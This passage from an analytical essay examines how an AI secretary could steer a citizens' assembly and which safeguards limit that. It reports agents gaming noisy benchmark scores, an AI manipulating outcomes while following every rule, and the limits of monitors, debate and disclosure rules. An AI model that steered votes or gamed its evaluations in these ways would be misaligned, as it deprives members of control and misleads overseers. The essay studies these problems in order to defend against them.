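A larger project at MIT collected 16 million AI responses about the 2024 US election and found that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). A single audit before the campaign would have missed these shifts.

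Other proposals concern the records kept during a consultation. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes an AI system built to analyse 4,325 responses to an EU consultation on rules for fairness online while keeping its findings traceable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that tracks people's contributions through to decisions, even when the work passes from one organisation to another. If feedback changes the criteria for a decision, the ledger should link the change to the evidence behind it. For the assembly, such a ledger could show when the clinic was dropped from the list of options and which comment or cost estimate led to that.

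### What if everybody already uses AI?

Comparison groups that don't use AI are becoming harder to find. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. If a city gave one assembly an AI secretary and another none, many members of the second would probably still ask a chatbot at home.

Suppose the secretary shifts the vote by four points, but half the members in the comparison group get the same push from their own chatbots. The difference between the groups would then be only two points, and detecting it would take about 580 assemblies per group instead of 146. Worse, the researchers might conclude that AI has little influence when it has influenced both groups.

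Excluding people who use AI would create a different bias, as an experiment on programming shows. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that software developers submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. Others refused to take part. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and probably underestimated how much AI speeds up work, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing.

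METR suggests giving everyone fixed tasks, or running shorter, more intensive experiments so that more people follow the rules. An assembly could similarly meet for a weekend without phones, although its members would still arrive with opinions that AI may have helped form. When everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare two models, or compare the secretary's choices with random ones. These comparisons can show which version of AI moves votes towards the park, but not what people would have decided without AI.

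### Influence through expectations

An AI can also affect a decision through what people expect it to do. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can change the traffic because drivers who see them may change their route. If the secretary predicts an easy win for the park, the clinic's supporters may stop arguing. Members might also vote for the park because they believe the secretary would be slow to build a clinic, even if it would start at once. Rerunning the secretary would find no slant in that case, because the cause is the members' belief.

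An experiment could separate the two kinds of influence by varying who writes the briefing and, independently, who members think wrote it. But this would mean deceiving some members, which would be hard to justify before a real vote. The researchers could instead tell every member that the author may be a human or an AI. Members who read the human's briefing and members who read the AI's would then have the same expectations, so any difference between the groups would come from the text. The result might not apply, however, once the city announces that an AI writes all its briefings.

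Chen and colleagues found that people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a partner's description if they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. People guessed who their partners were after the game, so they may have attributed descriptions they disliked to AI. In groups where three quarters of the members were AI agents, people were instead more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. Reactions measured while AI is still unusual in assemblies may therefore be of little help to a city in predicting how members will respond once it is common.

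## Which safeguards limit steering?

A city that measures its AI secretary's influence may discover a slant only after many votes, but it can also design the procedure so that a slant matters less from the start. It can have other people write or check the briefing, have a second adviser argue for a different result, and randomize choices such as the order of the options.

### Briefings that citizens write

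In a deliberative poll, an advisory group from competing sides usually checks the briefing before participants see it. Organisers ask for participants' opinions before the briefing and again after the discussion. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) says that opinions move most among people who knew least at the start. They are presumably learning, but they also depend most on whoever wrote the briefing. Organisers can separate the briefing's effect from the discussion's by also asking for opinions between the two. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a Danish assembly that did this.

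*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how ordinary voters write the briefing on a ballot measure in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. A state commission picks the measure, and a non-governmental organisation recruits 20 to 24 registered voters, drawn at random to reflect the electorate. For four or five days the panel questions advocates and experts. It then writes one page with the key facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to every voter.

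The study pools experiments on 13 such reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. Reading the page raised the share of correct answers to true-or-false questions by about 10 percentage points. Adding the page to the official voter guide raised the share from 49% to 60%. Democrats and Republicans learned about the same amount. Readers became less accurate on three of the 69 claims with enough respondents, though with so many tests this could be chance.

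The effect on votes is less clear. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports an experiment in which reading one panel's page changed how people intended to vote. But *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015), an evaluation of the first nine reviews, shows that the electorate agreed with only four of the seven panels that took a vote. In 2010 a panel opposed a measure for mandatory minimum sentences by 21 to 3. According to the evaluation, the panel's page probably reduced support for the measure, which still passed with 57%. In the later pooled study, this was the only page that did not improve readers' knowledge. If both findings are right, a carefully prepared briefing can change votes without making voters better informed, at least on the facts that researchers tested.

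Those tests also reveal little about omissions. A reader can learn every fact on the page and still not know that the depot floods.

### Who picks the sides?

The choice of speakers affects what a panel can learn. In 2014 the organisers shortened Oregon's reviews and dropped the background witnesses, so panellists heard mainly from advocates. This gives both sides a fair hearing but can create false balance, in which a weak claim looks stronger because it gets as much time as a well-supported one. Dividing the time according to the strength of the evidence avoids this, but then somebody has to judge the evidence before the panel does.

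One page for and one page against works for a yes-or-no question. The depot has three possible uses, so if the question is "Shall the city build homes?", supporters of a park and supporters of a clinic have to share the page against. Giving each plan its own page would be fairer, but only for plans already on the list.

Small panels are also unpredictable. In 2014 a panel in Oregon opposed labels on genetically modified food by 11 to 9, and one in Colorado supported them by 11 to 9. The measures and speakers differed, but either panel would have reached the opposite verdict if two members of its majority had changed sides. A panel's account of the facts is probably more useful to an assembly than its vote.

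### What can voters learn from an endorsement?

Only 36% of Oregon's voters read the panels' pages in 2014. An endorsement takes much less effort to use. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) models voters who know the current policy but not exactly what a proposal would do. A reliable endorser tells them only the direction of the change. A member who thinks the city already builds too many homes can safely vote no after learning that a plan means more, without knowing the number. A member who wants a few more homes still has to guess, because the plan might add ten or 500.

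In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia tested the idea on Californians leaving the polls in 1988, after they had voted on five complicated insurance initiatives. Voters who knew where prominent groups stood but could not answer questions about the initiatives themselves voted much like similar people who could. The comparison depends on whether Lupia's questions captured what an informed voter needs to know, but it suggests that knowing a group's position can replace a good deal of study.

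Lupia's model assumes that the endorser is perfectly reliable and that voters know it. Voters may find an endorser's reliability hard to judge when it is an AI. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned how far to trust an AI adviser only if they found out afterwards whether it had been right. An assembly that chooses a clinic over a park doesn't get full feedback of this kind, because it never sees how the park would have turned out. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (2014), Gastil would rather have busy voters take their cue from a citizens' panel, whose members resemble them and have studied the question.

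### Two advisers with opposite aims

Members can also learn from advisers they don't trust, if the advisers want different things. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn to a listener who knows their biases. Hearing both always helps the listener if their biases are opposed, but if both are biased in the same direction, the listener does no better than by hearing the less biased one alone.

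The depot's repairs, which cost up to £10 million, show why. The secretary wants to spend £1 million more than the true cost. Suppose a rival adviser wants to spend £1 million less than the true cost. The secretary names a figure, and the rival can accept it or name a lower one. The members adopt the lower figure only if it is at least £2 million below the secretary's.

1. The true cost is £6 million and the secretary says so. The rival would like to spend £5 million. If it accepts, spending is £1 million too high for it. If it objects, the members will go no higher than £4 million, which is £1 million too low. It has no reason to object.
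2. If the secretary says £7 million instead, the rival can answer £5 million and get exactly what it wants. The secretary would have done better to tell the truth.

The members' rule is sensible because the rival gains nothing by disputing a true figure, so an objection suggests that the secretary exaggerated. The rule fails when repairs cost less than £2 million, because the rival then cannot object by that much.

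If each adviser had a bias of £3 million, neither could convey anything alone, but the same method would still reveal any cost of £6 million or more. But in the 1999 draft of *A Model of Expertise*, two extremists reveal nothing, whether the listener hears one or both. The published paper adds that a longer debate, with a chance for rebuttal, can reveal the whole truth when the biases are opposed.

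Another safeguard is to consult two advisers on a decision with several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that the advisers can then usually reveal everything, however large their biases. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants extra money for education and the other for the military. The policymaker sets military spending using only the first analyst's report and education spending using only the second's, and healthcare gets the rest. Neither analyst can raise the item they favour, so neither gains by lying. But spending can't be negative, and the two reports might add up to more than the budget. The policymaker then knows that someone lied, but not who. Ambrus and Takahashi show that, with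 limits like this, the advisers no longer reveal everything if their biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions.

Competition can also help when advisers must report truthfully but can choose what to investigate. In the earlier example of persuasion by testing, members approved all 60 plans that passed the secretary's test, because half of them were good. A rival that wants every plan rejected could prove that one of the 60 is good. Only 29 of the other 59 are then good, so each has a 49% chance of being good and members reject them. The secretary can restore even odds by proving that one of the 59 is bad, and the two continue until members know which plans are good. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed in 2017 that more competition never reduces the information revealed in such a model, as long as each adviser can add any test to what the others provide. A laboratory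 experiment by Wu and Ye (2021), *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing persuaders revealed more information than a single persuader. A rival without access to the site or the builders' quotes could not prove which plans are good.

### AI debates before a human judge

AI researchers have studied rival advisers mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models far behind today's. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had read a text the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over a judge working alone when the judge and debaters had the same information.

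Later experiments tested judges who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61% to 60% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

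The comparison is harsh on the single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The study's figures imply that people judged correctly in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would judge correctly more often with it than with the debate, provided it was right more than about 70% of the time. A debate protects members from a bad adviser, but one side always argues for the wrong answer. Debate is most useful when members have no idea how far to trust the secretary.

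Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran newer experiments with 507 people and debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, using questions on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Debate raised individual accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started below that, so some of its gain may come from people who dropped a wrong belief and guessed. The more confident people were after the debate, the more often they were right.

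Combining several people's judgements in a vote that gave confident ones more weight raised accuracy further, from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before they answered a second time did not raise accuracy. An assembly might therefore benefit from voting privately on a disputed fact straight after hearing both sides.

Weaker AI judges got much less out of debate. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but four other commercial models showed no significant change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason, based on tests with code and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique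 worked about as well as a full debate, so a city could get much of the benefit by having a second system write one page of objections to each briefing.

However, finding a fault is easier than establishing the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models to debate mathematics problems, the critic learned to point out mistakes much more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right solution. Debate about the depot would similarly work best on questions with checkable answers, such as whether the site floods. Whether the city needs homes more than a clinic can't be checked in this way, so the better persuader may win. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. A human or a cheaper model would not be an equal opponent for the secretary.

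### Opposite aims, same blind spots

The economic models assume that both advisers know the truth. Two AI advisers may overlook the same fact, especially if they learned from the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more often among accurate models and among related ones. But one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

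*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes. But the measure overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs.

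Even partial overlap in what two advisers miss makes the second a weaker safeguard. If each missed an important fact one time in five, both would miss it one time in 25 if their misses were independent, but about one time in eight if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues had a panel of seven AI judges discuss their answers. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and an incorrect one 9% of the time. With a mix of models and assigned personalities, they abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and an incorrect one 28% of the time. The city could also ask people who live near the depot, whose knowledge doesn't come from a training set.

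### Leaving the order to chance

The simplest way to stop the secretary from favouring an option by position is to not let it choose the order. In a written vote, the organisers can use ballot rotation, which means printing several versions of the ballot paper so that each option comes first on an equal share of ballots. A computer can do almost the same by shuffling the list separately for each voter.

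Suppose 49 members firmly support the park, 45 firmly support homes, and five will vote for whichever comes first.

| How the city orders the list | Result | Chance that homes win |
|---|---|---|
| Homes always first | Homes, 50 to 49 | 100% |
| One coin toss for the whole assembly | Homes by 50 to 49, or the park by 54 to 45 | 50% |
| A separate coin toss for each member | Usually the park | 3% |

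A single toss favours neither plan in advance, but it decides the vote. With separate tosses, homes win only if all five undecided members see homes first, a chance of one in 32.

Some choices affect everyone at once, so the city can't shuffle them separately for each member. In the depot's majority cycle, the plan that enters last wins. Drawing lots for the order of the two-way votes would give homes, the park and the clinic each a one-in-three chance of winning. The secretary could no longer choose the winner, but the members would have no say in it either, beyond agreeing to use the lottery.

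Speaking order raises a similar problem, since an assembly can't hear the same speakers afresh in a different order. Carro and colleagues had the two debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. For their AI panels, they presented the judges' arguments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second, so that each judge had the same average position. A chair can also reverse the speaking order between rounds of a meeting. For summaries, the city can rerun the secretary on shuffled comments, as an auditor would, and look for points that appear in some summaries but not others.

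The AI secretary should not draw the lots itself. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found that inputs such as identification numbers influenced models' choices when they were asked to choose at random, so agents with shared inputs can fail to choose independently. A draw with numbered balls that anyone can watch is safer.

When there are too many arguments for people to read them all, the ones they see can also be chosen at random. Syed and colleagues compared random selection with a published rule that chose arguments based on who had endorsed them and how they responded to one another. In simulations with AI agents as voters, both methods covered about the same range of reasons when every submission gave reasons, but the rule did better when some gave none. Organised groups could still exploit the rule by submitting many versions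 of one argument. In one set-up, this cut the share of available reasons that voters saw from 81% to 34%, and limiting the weight of repeated authors raised it to only 44%. The rule's main advantage is that any voter can redo the calculation to check why they saw a particular argument.

Shuffling can't restore an option that was left out. If the secretary leaves the clinic off the list, homes beat the park by 66 to 33 in every order. Shuffling also doesn't help if the page on the park is better written than the others.

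### Which points of steering remain?

The nine points at which the secretary could steer the assembly need different safeguards.

| Point of steering | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that a matter needs a vote | None of these safeguards | The members never hear of it |
| Listing the options | Reviewers or a rival with the right to add options | Nobody thinks of the missing one |
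| Ordering the votes | A public draw | In a cycle, chance picks the winner |
| Wording the question and stating the fallback | Reviewers who check both, as well as tests on voters | The fallback itself may be bad |
| Writing the briefing | A citizens' panel, or a page of objections from a rival | False balance and shared blind spots |
| Answering in private | A rival that answers the same questions | Members may not ask it |
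| Summarising the discussion | A rival summary, and reruns with the comments shuffled | Every version omits the same warning |
| Ending the discussion | A draw among several suitable dates | Somebody has to choose the dates |
| Carrying out the decision | None of these safeguards | The secretary treats a major change as a detail |

Balanced briefings and objections from rivals don't help when the secretary files a matter as routine upkeep and it never reaches the assembly. A fixed list of decisions that require a vote would help more, as it does with referendums. After the vote, the members need someone other than the secretary to judge whether a clinic half the planned size is still the clinic they chose. The fallback is a third gap, because a briefing can describe a bad one accurately without improving it.

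## Can a rule against manipulation work for much more capable AI?

Most safeguards limit what an AI secretary may say or arrange. A more capable secretary might obey all of them and still determine the result, because it could foresee where each permitted choice would lead.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) gives an early version of this worry. An ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence his decision by putting a few good photos of one grandnephew on top. A rule could forbid that. But if the valet could bring him to the same decision through a gentle, enjoyable conversation, a list of forbidden methods wouldn't stop him.

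### The argument from foresight

Applied to the assembly, the argument has four premises:

1. The rules permit several agendas, wordings, briefings and dates, and these lead to different results.
2. The secretary can predict which choice leads to which result.
3. It has to choose.
4. Anyone who makes a choice knowing its result has in effect chosen the result.

If all four are true, the secretary decides what happens to the depot, even if every sentence it writes is honest.

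Permitted choices don't always lead to different results. If 80 members firmly want a clinic, the date of the vote hardly matters. But small effects can add up. Suppose the secretary makes ten choices between two options, such as which of two accurate charts to print, and each choice adds one vote to the park's total or takes one away. An auditor would find that no single choice changed the total by more than one vote. If the secretary chose at random, the park's total would change by four votes or fewer about 89% of the time. If it foresaw every effect, it could add or remove ten votes, and so decide the winner whenever the park would otherwise have got between 40 and 59 of the 99 votes.

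Current systems fall well short of such foresight. On the *Habermolt* platform, AI agents write opinions for absent users from stored notes about them. These opinions were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The models may have filled gaps in the notes with their own default views. In a forecast of a vote, such errors would all lean the same way instead of cancelling out.

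Forecasting how a whole assembly would act under several procedures is even harder, because members influence each other and the assembly only ever uses one of the procedures. But a model that served hundreds of cities could learn from how each assembly reacted. Even imperfect forecasts would give it some control, as in the earlier example of choosing whom to consult.

The last premise is the most doubtful. A clerk who lists options alphabetically may know which option that order favors, but doesn't choose the order for that reason. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Armstrong, thinks the AI's aim is what matters. He argued that people could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and if it lied, further questions would probably expose inconsistencies. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will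 as well as possible.

Wei Dai, another participant in that exchange, described an AI with no bad motive. It honestly offers to explain some moral arguments, but it overrates arguments of a certain kind and presents them so clearly that it convinces people of something false. Asking about its aims would reveal nothing wrong. Whether the secretary aimed at the result or only foresaw it matters for judging the secretary. It matters less for the members' control over the depot, because in both cases the result depended on the secretary's choice.

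### Would the rule still mean anything to the AI?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, doubts that a very capable system could keep a concept of manipulation. His *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people call a decision manipulated when they trace it to somebody else's will instead of the person's own, which treats a person's will as if nothing caused it. The better an AI could predict people, the more their deepest wishes would look to it like effects of their biology and surroundings, which it could change. It would then have no clear notion of leaving those wishes alone.

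Byrnes adds that skilled persuaders rarely think of themselves as manipulators. They describe what they do as counsel or inspiration, and read books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI pursuing a certain result might likewise classify its own influence as counsel rather than manipulation. It could learn to tell the two apart from human judgement, but that may not help if it can gradually change that judgement.

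A reader of Byrnes's draft replied that any mind that splits a problem into parts must stop the parts from rewriting each other's goals, so a workable concept of non-manipulation probably exists. The reader admitted that this argument doesn't show what the concept is.

Byrnes declines to comment on language models, which learn from human text how people use the word "manipulation". The argument is also weaker against narrow rules. A rule such as "Do not choose the order of votes because of who will win" is about how the secretary chooses, and it makes sense whether or not the members have free will.

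### Five ways to take the choice away

A city could fix the rules in advance, with options in alphabetical order, a standard briefing template and a vote on the last Saturday of the month. But this would make the process rigid. If a survey finds on Friday that half the site can't support a building, members still vote on Saturday. The secretary may also be able to choose which rule applies. If purchases below £50,000 need no vote, it can avoid a vote on a £90,000 fence by buying it in two halves.

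Drawing lots would stop the secretary from aiming its choices at a result, but the choices would still have effects. In the example with ten choices, a random selection would still change the park's total about three times in four. Armstrong similarly says that several technical safeguards at best turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk. Lots are also a bad way to choose information, because the briefing could end up mentioning the colour of the paint and leaving out flooding. And the secretary can get around a draw by choosing what goes into it. If four of the five dates it puts in the draw come after the visit to the overcrowded surgery, the vote has an 80% chance of following the visit.

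The city could instead forbid the secretary to forecast results. This would rule out systems like the Habermas Machine, which chooses statements by predicting how members will rank them. It would also make the secretary worse at explaining things. Byrnes argues that an AI can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether people end up understanding it, and what people understand affects what they want. The secretary could also get around the ban by predicting something closely related to votes, such as which briefing members will find most helpful. Byrnes also considers making an AI with great technical skill but little understanding of people, but expects a sufficiently capable one to figure them out eventually.

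A disclosure rule would make the secretary report how far the result depended on its choices. It might have to say that the clinic won but homes would have won if the votes had been held in a different order. Members could then decide whether to vote again. But in a majority cycle, every possible winner would come with such a notice, and members might stop accepting any result. The secretary could also choose which alternatives to count. If it tested 1,000 variants of the procedure and 990 differed from the original only in punctuation, it could truthfully report that the clinic won in at least 99% of them. Enríquez and colleagues warn that a system can be fully open about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

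Finally, people could keep some stages for themselves, such as setting the agenda and holding the last discussion before a vote. This takes more time, and people also steer decisions. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) describe European Union citizens' panels in which the organisers pooled the groups' proposals and wrote the final set for the vote. They note that the biases of human translators and facilitators can affect the outcome. AI could still influence a human stage indirectly, for example if the chair sets the agenda after reading an AI summary.

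These measures work better together because each blocks a different kind of manipulation. If members list the options themselves and a person draws the order in public, the secretary can't choose which options enter the draw or rig the order.

### Can developers train and test for it?

Developers who write a rule against manipulation also have to train the AI to follow it and check that it does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that this can work well when a failure is easy to score. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

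Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best each time. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

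None of the ten failures involved steering a group. Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief, and deception as saying, under pressure, something the model knows is false. A secretary that holds the clinic back until the second vote does neither. The researchers say their results may not extend to tasks that are hard to supervise, and that the agents have no score to improve without a benchmark.

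Developers could probably build a partial benchmark for steering by rerunning the secretary on simulated assemblies and counting how often the leaders' stated preference changed the agenda, the date or the briefing. They would need several such tests, because Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark didn't generalise. They would also need to check that the secretary remained useful, since one that wrote the same three sentences for every assembly would get a perfect score.

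This benchmark would still miss any slant that every copy shared. Real assemblies also take weeks to reach one result, whereas the agents could test many ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Simulated members are faster but may not react as people do.

AI agents can also exploit noisy scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Votes in a simulated assembly would vary a lot randomly, which would make resubmitting more rewarding.

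Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about honest mistakes that nobody notices, whereas cheating at least leaves traces that a monitor can look for. An AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing safety research with a serious error, and developers would wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. Such mistakes seem especially likely to go unnoticed in research on steering, because somebody has to judge what a fair procedure would have looked like, and there is no answer key to check that judgment against.

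Friedl and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The AI might instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true, which match honest answers only as long as people can tell whether an answer is true. This weakens the disclosure rule, because members couldn't check a report about votes that never took place. However, the theorem doesn't show that honest AI is unlikely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings.

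In 2023 Carroll and colleagues concluded that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody could rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Researchers now have much better measurements for individual conversations, but the conclusion still seems right for the steering of groups.

### Should AI help people deliberate at all?

Some critics would be dissatisfied even with an AI secretary that passed every test, because they object to AI's role in deliberation and not just to manipulation.

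Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI in public deliberation. Good deliberation needs trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants, so a typical citizens' assembly has only 50 to 200 members. AI could translate, moderate and summarise for thousands of people at little extra cost. They still want AI kept separate from formal decisions. They prefer systems that find agreement among statements people wrote themselves, because systems that write the statements risk replacing people's judgement. They also acknowledge that parts of this have been shown to work in carefully designed settings, but not reliably in ordinary use.

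Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what machine-generated consensus amounts to, whom it includes and what kind of reasoning lies behind it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as making the stronger claim that optimising for consensus may be fundamentally at odds with deliberation. This claim is worth taking seriously because people's agreement after an argument is some evidence that the proposal survived objections. If a system picked the proposal because it predicted that they would accept it, their agreement is weaker evidence, even if the proposal is a fair compromise.

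Oleart and Palomo Hernández go further and call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens", because participants rank statements and never answer each other. This is a little too strong, since participants' critiques do change the next draft. But their main objection is to citizens' assemblies themselves, which they say treat people as separate individuals and leave out the parties, unions and movements through which people exercise power. They argue that AI makes this worse by adding another layer between people, owned mostly by a few large companies.

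They observed a 2023 European panel on virtual worlds. Organisers gave participants headsets to meet as avatars, but the session took place almost entirely by video call. The panel's recommendations were very friendly to business, though one panel can't show that the technology, or even the format, caused them. The objection does identify a limit of a rule against manipulation, which is that it can't give residents power. Residents might gain more power if a tenants' association could force the city to reopen the depot decision than they would from a perfectly neutral secretary.

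### No influence, or influence that people can challenge?

The strictest version of the rule would forbid an AI from affecting the result at all. Byrnes discusses Max Harms's stopgap proposal to penalise an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want, though he later added that this might be an overstatement. The problem is clearer for votes than for values, because a strict rule would stop the secretary from mentioning that the depot floods.

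A weaker rule would allow influence that people can see, contest and reverse. Zaghouani proposes a detailed design for AI-written group statements, though it is still a blueprint. The system would link each clause of a statement to the comments behind it. To test a link, it would remove a comment, rewrite the statement and check whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them three times per round, or up to about five if they belong to a very small group. People would approve the final text and could veto it. *Habermolt* already lets users edit or withdraw what their agents wrote, and then recalculates the group's result.

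The two standards would permit the secretary to do very different things:

| Task | No influence, compared with having no AI | Visible, contestable and reversible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a member's speech | Forbidden if it wins votes that the member would otherwise have missed | Allowed, if the original is available |
| Warning that the site floods | Forbidden if it changes votes | Allowed, with the source and time for replies |
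| Summarising the discussion | Forbidden if it changes votes | Allowed, if members can trace and challenge each sentence |
| Arguing for the clinic on request | Forbidden if it persuades anyone | Allowed, if others can see the argument and answer it |
| Setting the order of votes | Forbidden if the order matters | Allowed, if members know its effect and can change it |
| Carrying out the decision | Allowed | Allowed, with a pause before any step that nobody can undo |

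Carroll and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an AI that does only what is clearly beneficial may do very little, while a more active AI depends on someone's difficult judgement about which influence is acceptable. A city can settle this trade-off differently for different tasks. Members learn nothing about homes or clinics from the order of votes, so the city loses little by taking control of the order away from the secretary completely. A flood warning is useful because it might change votes, so the weaker standard suits it better.

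The weaker standard also has gaps. Members can't challenge an omission they don't know about, and a right to reverse a decision protects them only if they still want to use it. Suppose they favour homes in January and, after five months of conversations with the secretary, vote for a clinic in June. They could reverse the vote but no longer want to. In the exchange with Armstrong, Christiano said an AI should answer to people as they are now, and Dai objected that the AI can then change the target it is supposed to follow.

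One remedy would be to have a new sample of residents, who have never used the secretary, hear the same evidence from other people before building starts. If they also choose the clinic, the evidence probably persuaded the members. If they choose homes, the members have a reason to reconsider, although two honest assemblies can disagree by chance.
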